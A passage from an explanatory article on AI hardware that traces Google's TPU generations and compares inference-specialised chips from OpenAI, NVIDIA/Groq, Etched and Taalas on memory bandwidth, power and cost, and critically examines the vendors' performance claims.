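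TPU v3 changed little of TPU v2's logic because most of the team was still getting the earlier chip to work. Better layout made room for twice as many matrix arrays on a chip only 6 percent larger, and water cooling let it draw more power.

### Ten lessons

In 2020, Google introduced TPU v4i, an inference chip that accompanied the more powerful TPU v4. Its designers explained their choices in a 2021 paper, *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i*. In several of the lessons, they revise decisions made for the first TPU. Some networks lost too much accuracy when developers converted them to 8-bit integers, so TPU v4i also supports bfloat16. It can therefore reproduce the training chips' results, and developers can deploy a new model without first adapting it to different arithmetic.

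Another lesson was to preserve the compiler instead of the instruction set. CPU makers usually have to keep old instructions working because customers' programs use them. Google's programmers write networks in a framework, and the XLA compiler translates them for each TPU generation. The designers could therefore change the instructions and still keep years of compiler improvements.

The paper also estimates that Google's networks grew by about 50 percent a year in both memory and computation. At that rate, a network would be 7.6 times larger after two years of chip design and three years of service. Each server also had to switch quickly between many models, so the designers kept large external memories instead of relying on the chip's own. They chose air cooling because Google needs inference chips in data centres near its users, and many of those buildings had no liquid cooling.

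### From recurrent networks to Transformers

Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues (2023), in *TPU v4*, published the shares of TPUs that ran each kind of network:

| Kind of network | July 2016, inference | April 2019, training and inference | February 2020, inference | October 2022, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptrons and recommendation models | 61% | 27% | 25% | 24% |
| Recurrent | 29% | 21% | 29% | 2% |
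| Convolutional | 5% | 24% | 18% | 12% |
| Transformer | – | 21% | 28% | 57% |

Some columns measure inference and others measure training, so comparing them overstates how quickly some networks disappeared. Recurrent networks had the same share of inference in 2020 as in 2016, and their fall to 2 percent appears only in the training figures. Google may have kept serving old recurrent models after it stopped training new ones. Transformers rose in both, from nothing to 28 percent of inference in less than four years and to 57 percent of training by 2022. Large language models alone made up 31 percent of training.

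Google began designing TPU v4 two years before GPT-3 drew wide interest to large language models, yet the chip ran them well. Training PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights, took 50 days and used 57.8 percent of the chips' peak arithmetic rate. Jouppi and colleagues note that special circuits for recurrent networks would have been little use by then.

This success was partly luck, because Transformers rely on the matrix multiplication that TPUs already did best. Hooker's argument suggests that it wasn't only luck, since Google's own researchers invented the Transformer, and it became popular partly because it can process a whole text in parallel on existing chips. TPU v4 might have performed worse on an equally good network that used little matrix multiplication.

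According to Gartenberg, Jouppi's team gave up the last 10 to 20 percent of possible optimisation because it couldn't know what future models would look like. A chip 20 percent faster on current networks but half as fast on new ones would have been slower overall than the flexible chip the team built once new networks made up more than 14 percent of the work. Transformers passed that share within two years of their invention.

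The TPU also contains some narrower circuits. Since TPU v2, it has included SparseCores, small processors for embeddings, the tables in which recommendation models look up a list of numbers for each word, product or video. These lookups read from scattered places in memory, which would leave a matrix array idle. SparseCores are worth including because they are small and serve a large share of the workload. On TPU v4, they use about 5 percent of the chip's area and power, while recommendation models use 24 percent of the TPUs. A recommendation model runs five to seven times slower if Google keeps the tables in the CPUs' memory instead, so Google would have needed about 2 to 2.4 times as many chips to do the same total work that way.

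Google can also change its models to suit its chips. One recommendation model went through 43 versions in five years and ran on all five TPU products of that period. An automatic search made the model over 10 percent faster by shifting some of its work between the SparseCores and matrix arrays. Jouppi and colleagues say that such a gain used to take a team of more than ten experts about half a year.

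By the time of TPU v4, GPUs had matrix circuits too, and the TPU's lead over them had shrunk. TPU v4 was 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast as NVIDIA's A100 on standard training tests, using the same number of chips or slightly fewer, and the A100 used 1.3 to 1.9 times as much power. The first TPU had been 15 times as fast as NVIDIA's K80 GPU. That earlier test measured inference rather than training, but NVIDIA's changes to its GPUs probably explain much of the drop. Google's engineers attribute part of the remaining energy gap to the TPU's larger on-chip memory and to its arrays, which use each input 128 times, compared with four times on the A100.

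### Two chips in 2026

In April 2026, Google announced TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, give their specifications:

| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| Peak with 4-bit numbers, trillion operations per second | 12,600 | 10,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second | 6,528 | 8,601 |
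| On-chip memory for vectors | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Network | 3D torus, up to 9,600 chips | Boardfly, up to 1,152 chips |
| Special circuits | SparseCores | Unit for combining results from several cores |
| Performance per dollar relative to Ironwood, the previous TPU | Up to 2.7× for training | Up to 1.8× for inference |

TPU 8i has a fifth less arithmetic speed than TPU 8t but a third more memory bandwidth, which suits decoding. It needs about 1,170 operations per byte to reach its peak speed, compared with 1,930 for TPU 8t. Google increased its on-chip memory to hold more of the key-value cache, but that memory still can't hold a very large model. A trillion 4-bit weights take up 500 gigabytes, or 434 megabytes per chip across 1,152 chips, before counting any cache.

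The networks also suit different communication patterns. A 3D torus arranges chips in a three-dimensional grid and connects the ends of each row. This works well in training, when chips exchange most of their data with neighbours. In a torus of 8 by 8 by 16 chips, the longest trip between two chips takes 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 steps. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, which may be on any chip, so long trips are common. Boardfly arranges chips in groups and links the groups directly, which cuts the longest trip to seven steps.

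In *Our eighth generation TPUs* (Vahdat), Google explains that it foresaw growing demand for inference several years ago and that AI agents magnify small delays because they send many requests in sequence. More demand also makes it easier to pay for a second design.

Google had already paired TPU v4 with TPU v4i, so Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* exaggerates how new this division was. The first TPU was also specialized, since it could only run finished models, not train them. xpu.pub's *Google TPUv8* correctly notes that some previous generations also had separate versions.

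Google's stated gains are upper limits, and they compare the new chips only with its previous one. NVIDIA's Rubin does roughly three times as many 4-bit operations per second as each new chip and has more than twice the memory bandwidth. But Google doesn't pay NVIDIA's profit margin and can connect thousands of TPUs, so its computing could still be cheaper even with slower chips.

Both new chips remain programmable. Gupta and Mugazambi say that code written for Ironwood also runs on them, and that XLA handles the different networks and special circuits. Vahdat says each chip can run various workloads, including those meant for the other. If Google has misjudged how much inference it will need, it can use some TPU 8i chips for training, though less efficiently.

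## Chips built only to run language models

Google can still use its inference chip, TPU 8i, for training if demand changes. Other companies have given up that option and designed chips only for running finished language models. OpenAI's Jalapeño runs many kinds of models, while NVIDIA's Groq 3 handles one part of decode. Etched set out to build a chip for a single family of networks, and Taalas makes a chip that contains one particular model.

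### OpenAI's Jalapeño

Like Google's TPUs, Jalapeño has systolic arrays for matrix multiplication, vector units for other steps and high-bandwidth memory. Its designers mainly tried to shorten the time these parts spend waiting for one another. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report from a chip-design conference, explains why. A rack of 128 chips can read more than a petabyte (a million gigabytes) per second from memory. If bandwidth were the only limit, each user could receive 1,000 to 2,000 tokens per second, but real speeds are well below that because the arithmetic units have to wait for data to arrive.

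On a GPU, every processor can read any part of the memory, so requests pass through a large shared system that adds delay. Jalapeño divides its memory into slices and gives each group of cores a short path to its own slice. Suppose two cores share the weights from the systolic array example, with one column each, and the input is (1, 3):

```
core 1 holds (2, 1):    2×1 = 2      1×1 = 1
core 2 holds (1, 4):    1×3 = 3      4×3 = 12
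sum of both cores:          5           13
```

Each core reads weights only from its own slice, and only the partial sums cross the chip. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, each core sends 4,096 sums while the 16.8 million weights stay in place. A dedicated network on the chip adds up these sums, and a slower general network carries everything else.

Jalapeño's matrix units also work well on small matrices, which matters when few users share a chip. If 16 inputs pass through a systolic array that must then empty before its next task, a 256 by 256 array is busy 3 percent of the time and a 32 by 32 array 21 percent. But the smaller array reuses each input fewer times. Shan and colleagues don't give the exact size of Jalapeño's arrays, but say the arrays avoid the sudden slowdowns that occur on TPUs when a layer's dimensions don't fit.

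Jalapeño is closer to a CPU than most accelerators are in that its cores have caches and can reorder instructions, while other designs rely on scratchpads. This avoids some fixed delays but makes timing harder to predict, so a programmer has to request data early enough for it to arrive in time. OpenAI leaves much of this tuning to the AI that writes its kernels.

### One chip for both phases

Many operators of GPUs assign some chips to prefill and others to decode, because each group then runs faster. OpenAI decided against this for Jalapeño. Suppose a company assigns 40 chips to prefill and 60 to decode, which matches demand. Then users start sending longer prompts and asking for shorter replies, and prefill grows to 60 percent of the work. The 40 prefill chips limit the whole system to two-thirds of its former output, leaving 33 decode chips idle. A hundred identical chips that could do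 either job would maintain their full output. The separate groups would have to be 50 percent faster than the identical chips to match it.

Separate groups also have to send each conversation's key-value cache across the network before decode can start. On Jalapeño, the cache stays in place, and the chip switches off the circuits the current phase doesn't need, though these still take up silicon that OpenAI has paid for. Shan and colleagues accept that separate groups can be the better choice when demand is large, stable and predictable.

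### Jalapeño against Blackwell and Rubin

In August 2026, OpenAI published tests against two systems based on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. In each pair of figures, Jalapeño's comes first:

| Model | NVIDIA system | Jalapeño's lead in work per watt | Seconds for a complete request | Fastest speed, tokens per second per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 1.9× | 1.03 and 1.80 | 1,459 and 535 |
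| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 1.7× | 1.65 and 5.99 | 700 and 169 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 1.5× | 1.56 and 5.31 | 694 and 182 |

OpenAI also reports that Jalapeño had 104 times the GB300's throughput on DeepSeek R1 at 169 tokens per second per user, the highest speed the GB300 reached. A GPU can go that fast only by serving very few people at once, while Jalapeño could still serve many. The 1.7-fold lead, measured with both systems at their highest throughput, is a better guide to the cost of serving many users.

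OpenAI calculated work per watt from each chip's rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño and 1,200 or 1,400 for NVIDIA's chips. This leaves out a lot of the electricity used to run them. Shan and colleagues put the power draw of a rack of 128 Jalapeños and the servers that control it at about 160 kilowatts, or 1,250 watts per chip. When they repeated the comparison using all the power that a data centre takes from the grid, Jalapeño still beat Blackwell at almost every setting.

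The table also leaves out speculative decoding, a technique that many NVIDIA systems use. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass, which takes little longer than producing a single token. With seven guesses, one pass yields up to eight tokens. If each guess has an 80 percent chance of being right and the system discards everything after the first mistake, a pass yields 4.2 tokens on average. OpenAI hadn't added speculative decoding to Jalapeño by August. When only the GB300 used it, Jalapeño's lead over the GB300 in running DeepSeek R1 fell from 1.7 to 1.5 times in work per watt and from 3.6 to 2.2 times in response time.

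Blackwell is a weak basis for comparison in any case, because Jalapeño uses HBM4, a newer generation of high-bandwidth memory. NVIDIA's Rubin also uses HBM4 and was already reaching customers in August, when OpenAI had only engineering samples of Jalapeño. Shan and colleagues therefore compared Jalapeño with the first Rubin results, which NVIDIA and the cloud company CoreWeave had published in July. Jalapeño produced more tokens per megawatt, even though only Rubin used speculative decoding. The two chips produced almost the same number of tokens per dollar. Jalapeño's result on cost is partly due to OpenAI paying Broadcom's profit margin instead of NVIDIA's higher one.

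The specifications suggest where the advantage in power comes from:

| | Jalapeño | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Peak with 4-bit numbers, trillion operations per second | 13,400 | 35,000 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 15.4 | 19.2 |
| Rated power, watts | 700 | 1,800–2,300 |
| Peak per watt, trillion operations per second | 19 | 15–19 |
| Bandwidth per kilowatt, terabytes per second | 22 | 8–11 |
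| Operations per byte needed to reach the peak | 870 | 1,820 |

At Rubin's lower power setting, Jalapeño and Rubin do the same amount of arithmetic per watt, which fits Dally and colleagues' finding that a dedicated chip gains little on the matrix multiplication itself. Jalapeño's specialisation is in its memory, which delivers at least twice as much data per watt as Rubin's, as decode requires.

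Both results in the Rubin comparison were early and should improve. A revised Jalapeño, which OpenAI has already sent for manufacture, should do about 25 percent more work per watt than the version tested.

### Nine months or sixteen

OpenAI reports in *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil LLM-optimized inference chip* (2026) that the chip took nine months from initial design to tape-out. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months, from an earlier starting point. OpenAI began hiring the team in mid-2024 and settled on the general architecture late that year. The nine months run from early 2025, when engineers wrote the first code describing the circuits, to the tape-out in November.

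The longer figure is fairer to compare with Hooker's two to three years for a typical chip, since someone has to decide what to build before writing any code. Using it also lowers the estimated value of speed. In the earlier example of a company that replaces rented GPUs, a 16-month project would save about $750 million, compared with just over $1 billion for a nine-month one.

OpenAI's announcement also includes the phrase "from design to production in nine months", which is wrong if production means supplying data centres. The company plans a small deployment by the end of 2026. Shan and colleagues expect most of the output in late 2027, more than three years after the first hires.

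AI probably shortened the design work. It helped engineers compare possible circuits and made the matrix units 10 percent smaller, and the team could make major changes until the day it froze the design. OpenAI also has a simulator that predicts the chip's speed to within 5 percent, so programmers can test ideas without the hardware.

### What OpenAI still buys

Jalapeño is programmable enough to run the video game *Doom* at 36 frames per second and a simulation of flowing liquid, both with code that Codex wrote. But OpenAI didn't design the chip for training, and the company will keep deploying chips from NVIDIA and others for training and inference. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware work, described Jalapeño as one part of a supply that also includes NVIDIA and AMD, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*. OpenAI is developing a second generation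 and planning a third.

Anthropic confirmed in August 2026 that it was also looking into designing its own chips, according to Axios, which gives no details of the design or schedule. The company has an agreement with AMD to deploy up to 2 gigawatts of MI450 GPUs, so it isn't counting on its own chips to meet demand soon.

### Groq 3 and its half a gigabyte

Unlike OpenAI, NVIDIA divided the work between two kinds of chip. In December 2025, it licensed technology from Groq, a startup that made fast inference chips, and hired Groq's founder, in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion. The first chip from the deal, Groq 3, appeared in March 2026.

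Groq 3 keeps a model's weights in SRAM, the fast memory that processors use for caches. ServeTheHome's *Decoding the Future of Inference At NVIDIA* (2026) gives the memory's bandwidth as 150 terabytes per second, nearly ten times Jalapeño's. The compiler sets in advance when every instruction will run and when its data will arrive, so the chip needs no scheduling circuits.

But each chip holds only 500 megabytes. It could read its entire memory 300,000 times a second, while Jalapeño could read its own only 66 times. Holler criticised the same imbalance in the neural chips of 1990. NVIDIA addresses it by spreading one large model over hundreds of chips and sharing them among many users. For AI agents that exchange messages with one another, NVIDIA aims for up to 1,500 tokens per second. One such user would need only 1,500 of the 300,000 reads each second, leaving plenty for others.

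A rack contains 256 of these chips, with a combined memory of 128 gigabytes, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts the Groq 3 language processing unit, a dedicated inference chip* (2026). A single Jalapeño chip has more. A model with a trillion 4-bit weights takes up 500 gigabytes, so storing the weights alone would require 1,000 Groq chips, or almost four racks, and storing conversations would require additional memory.

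NVIDIA therefore keeps the key-value cache on its Rubin GPUs, which also do the prefill and calculate attention during decode. Groq 3 runs the feed-forward networks, the large matrix multiplications that follow attention in each layer and use most of a model's weights. Because attention and feed-forward steps alternate, every token has to pass between the GPUs and the Groq chips at each layer.

NVIDIA says that the combination produces up to 35 times as much output per megawatt as Grace Blackwell, its previous generation. The comparison fixes the speed per user at a level where GPUs do badly. Part of the gain therefore comes from Rubin, and part comes from the choice of speed, as it does in OpenAI's 104-fold figure. Customers who accept slower replies gain much less.

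The customer also takes on the risk that OpenAI wanted to avoid. If conversations become longer, the GPUs that handle attention fall behind and the Groq chips wait for them. If the next model has twice as many weights, the customer needs twice as many Groq chips to hold them, even if the number of users stays the same.

### Etched and the transformer-only chip

Etched, a startup in California, planned to go further and build the Transformer architecture into the circuits of its chip, Sohu (*Etched is Making the Biggest Bet in AI*, 2024). Sohu would run any Transformer, but no convolutional or recurrent networks and few recommendation models. If state-space models such as Mamba replaced Transformers, Etched wrote, "our chips will be useless". In return for this specialization, eight Sohu chips would produce over 500,000 tokens per second with Llama 70B and replace 160 of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs.

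Etched supported this with a count of the H100's transistors:

```
528 tensor cores × 512 multiply-and-add circuits × 10,000 transistors = 2.7 billion
2.7 billion / 80 billion transistors on the chip                      ≈ 3.3%
```

It concluded that most of a GPU's area goes on programmability, and that a chip without it could hold far more arithmetic.

The count is about right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Wafer's *breaking down Etched's Sohu*, which its author calls speculative, accounts for the other transistors. The H100's largest cache takes up about 17 billion of them. Smaller memories, registers and connections to other chips take up much of the rest, and any fast inference chip needs these too. Wafer estimates that a Transformer-only design could remove 10 to 15 percent of the chip, mainly the circuits that fetch, decode and schedule instructions. New arithmetic units also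 need registers and memory, so the chip would have room for two to three times as much arithmetic, not thirty times.

Transistor counts also leave out power. Dally and colleagues' figures imply that a dedicated circuit uses at most 23 percent less energy per multiplication than a tensor core. If so, a chip with three times as many multipliers, all in use, would draw more than twice as much power for arithmetic.

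Wafer still finds a 20-fold gain over the H100 plausible in favourable conditions, for other reasons. The gain would be 18-fold if the chip had three times the arithmetic capacity, used three times as large a share of it, and gained another factor of two by running attention and the feed-forward networks at the same time. Etched's patents describe such a design, with a systolic array for the weights, a separate circuit for attention, and separate memory for each, so that reading weights never delays reading the key-value cache.

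Those conditions include short conversations. Etched's figure assumes prompts of 2,048 tokens and replies of 128, so the work is mostly prefill. That suits a chip with a lot of computing power but, by Wafer's estimate, only 1.4 times the H100's memory bandwidth. Memory capacity is a second limit. Wafer estimates that eight chips would have 1,152 gigabytes, of which the model would take up about 140. The key-value cache needs 160 kilobytes per token, so the remaining memory could hold 1,000 conversations of 2,048 tokens, but not 1,000 of 8,192. It could hold only about 70 conversations of 88,000 tokens, the median in one of SemiAnalysis' AgentX tests.

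### From Transformers to inference in general

The chip that Etched produced is less specialised than Sohu was meant to be. In June 2026, Etched announced working hardware that ran DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama and Mamba, and said its systems were "designed to support models of all shapes" (Etched, 2026). Mamba is one of the architectures that could have made Sohu useless. Etched didn't explain what had changed or give any speeds. The change reduces Etched's risk, since several companies now release models that combine attention with Mamba-like layers, which a strictly Transformer-only chip couldn't run.

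Etched's chips probably still have some limits. Shan and colleagues list them among chips with very large systolic arrays, which can sit partly idle unless they serve many users at once or the model's layers are exactly the right size.

Etched delivered its first rack in August 2026, to the trading firm Jane Street. Etched's *From Zero to One* (2026) quotes Jane Street as "pleased with the early results", but Jane Street also led the $700 million investment in Etched announced in the same post. Neither company published measurements.

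In 2024, Etched argued that with more than $10 billion of spending on inference for a single model, a 1 percent improvement would justify a chip that cost $50 million to $100 million. This is consistent with the break-even rule, under which such a chip needs $5 billion to $10 billion of work at s = 1.01. But by June 2026, Etched had raised $800 million without delivering a rack. Some of that money went on a factory and a data centre rather than the design. If a comparable project cost $800 million, a 1 percent improvement would need $81 billion of work to break even.

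### Taalas and the model in the wiring

Groq 3 reads weights from very fast memory. Taalas's first chip, HC1, does not have to read them at all, because the weights of Llama 3.1 8B are permanently wired into the chip, next to the circuits that use them. Taalas co-founder Bajic reports that HC1 generates about 17,000 tokens per second for one user.

That speed would be very hard to match on an ordinary chip. Even at three bits per weight, the model takes up 3 gigabytes, and reading it 17,000 times a second would require 51 terabytes per second, more than three times Jalapeño's bandwidth. SRAM could supply the data fast enough but would take up too much space. It uses six transistors per bit, so the weights alone would need 144 billion transistors. According to heise online, HC1 has 53 billion in total and measures 815 square millimetres, close to the largest chip a factory can make. Futurum's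 *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* (2026) repeats the company's explanation of how the weights fit, which is that one transistor can both store a weight and perform its multiplication. It puts the chip's power at about 200 watts.

On the same model, Cerebras' chips reach about 2,000 tokens per second for each user and Groq's earlier ones about 600, according to Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*. Taalas claims 73 times the speed of NVIDIA's H200, which implies about 230 tokens per second for the H200. These figures measure speed for one user, not a chip's total throughput. The speed of Taalas' chip isn't in much doubt, because the company offers a public chatbot that runs on it, but the figures for power and cost come only from the company.

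### Lower quality and small adapters

HC1 stores most weights in three bits, which can represent only eight values, and the rest in six. Bajic admits this makes the answers worse than those of the same model on a GPU. Kaitchup's author, who tested the model as a contractor for Taalas, says the loss of quality is clear. A GPU also decodes faster with shorter weights, so some of HC1's speed comes from giving up accuracy rather than from the fixed circuit. The company's second chip, HC2, will use a standard 4-bit format.

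Users can still adjust the model with low-rank adapters. An adapter leaves the large matrix alone and adds the product of two thin ones. Take the weights from the Jalapeño example, the input (1, 3), and an adapter made of the row (0, 1) and the column (1, −1):

```
fixed weights:    2×1 + 1×3 = 5        1×1 + 4×3 = 13
adapter row:      0×1 + 1×3 = 3
adapter column:   1×3 = 3              −1×3 = −3
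result:           5 + 3 = 8            13 − 3 = 10
```

The chip now behaves as if its weights were 2, 2, 1 and 3 instead of 2, 1, 1 and 4. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter made of 16 rows and 16 columns of that length has 131,072 numbers, less than 1 percent as many as the matrix. The adapter can adjust the model to a writing style or a narrow task, but it can't give an 8-billion-weight model the abilities of a much larger one.

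Running a different model requires a new chip. Taalas says it changes only two of the chip's roughly 100 layers and can turn a new model into hardware in two months. Liu and colleagues' proposal would require a larger change, replacing about ten of 70 masks.

Model size is a harder problem. CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026) reports that HC2 is for models of about 20 billion weights. If one chip can hold no more than that, a trillion-weight model would need 50 chips. Each would contain a different part of the model, so Taalas would have to prepare 50 different pairs of chip layers. In February 2026, Bajic planned to deploy a leading model on HC2 that winter.

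### AMD's purchase of Taalas

In August 2026, AMD (2026) announced an agreement to buy Taalas. It completed the purchase on November 17 for about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, according to *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026) on the Korean news site iNews24. Up to $1.4 billion of that depends on conditions, which limits AMD's loss if the technology disappoints. Taalas had spent only $30 million on its first product.

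AMD intends to add the technology to future accelerators and combine it with its Instinct GPUs. Futurum doubts AMD will keep selling chips like HC1. It thinks AMD mainly wanted the two-month process and the engineers, who could build fixed circuits for a large customer's most common operations into part of a GPU.

Another use could be speculative decoding, in which a hardwired model drafts tokens for a larger model on a GPU to check. Errors from 3-bit weights would slow generation somewhat but wouldn't affect the answers, and the GPU's owner could still update the larger model. The drafts would have to travel between chips, though, and Shan and colleagues warn that this delay can cancel out the time that drafting saves.

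### The life of a model and the life of a chip

Meta released Llama 3.1 8B in July 2024 (Willison, 2026, *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*), so the model was 19 months old when Taalas announced HC1. Most of that delay came from developing the first chip of its kind, and chips for later models should take less time. If a model is popular for a year and its chip takes two months to make, the chip is useful for ten months. A company that hardwires its own model could recover some of those two months by starting on the chip before it releases the model.

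Ten months is very short compared with the three years of demand that Hooker considers the minimum for a new chip. It could still be enough if the hardware is cheap. Bajic claims that HC1 costs 20 times less to build than the alternatives. Suppose a conventional system costs $1 million and lasts five years, or $200,000 a year, and a hardwired system that does the same work costs $50,000:

| Useful life of the hardwired system | Cost per year if it costs $50,000 | Cost per year if it costs $200,000 |
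|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| 1 year | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| 3 years | $17,000 | $67,000 |

If the hardwired system is 20 times cheaper, as claimed, it only has to last three months to match the conventional one on cost. If it is five times cheaper, it has to last a year. These figures leave out electricity, which would favour Taalas, and the cost of preparing each new model, which would count against it. They also assume that customers keep the system busy for its whole life, although a better model may appear at any time.

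Some chips fix a model's architecture but not its weights, and architectures change more slowly than weights. Etched argued in 2024 that GPT-2 and Llama 3, released five years apart, have nearly the same structure. Wafer replies that the details change every 6 to 12 months, including the form of attention, the number formats and how a model divides work among its subnetworks. The effect of such a change depends on what the chip has fixed. DeepSeek R1's compressed attention needed only a new kernel on Jalapeño, but it could have required a new design for a chip with fixed circuits for standard attention.

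A company that discovers a serious fault in its model can load corrected weights onto Jalapeño as soon as it has them. On HC1, it can try to correct the fault with an adapter, but if that doesn't work, it has to withdraw the model or wait two months for new chips.
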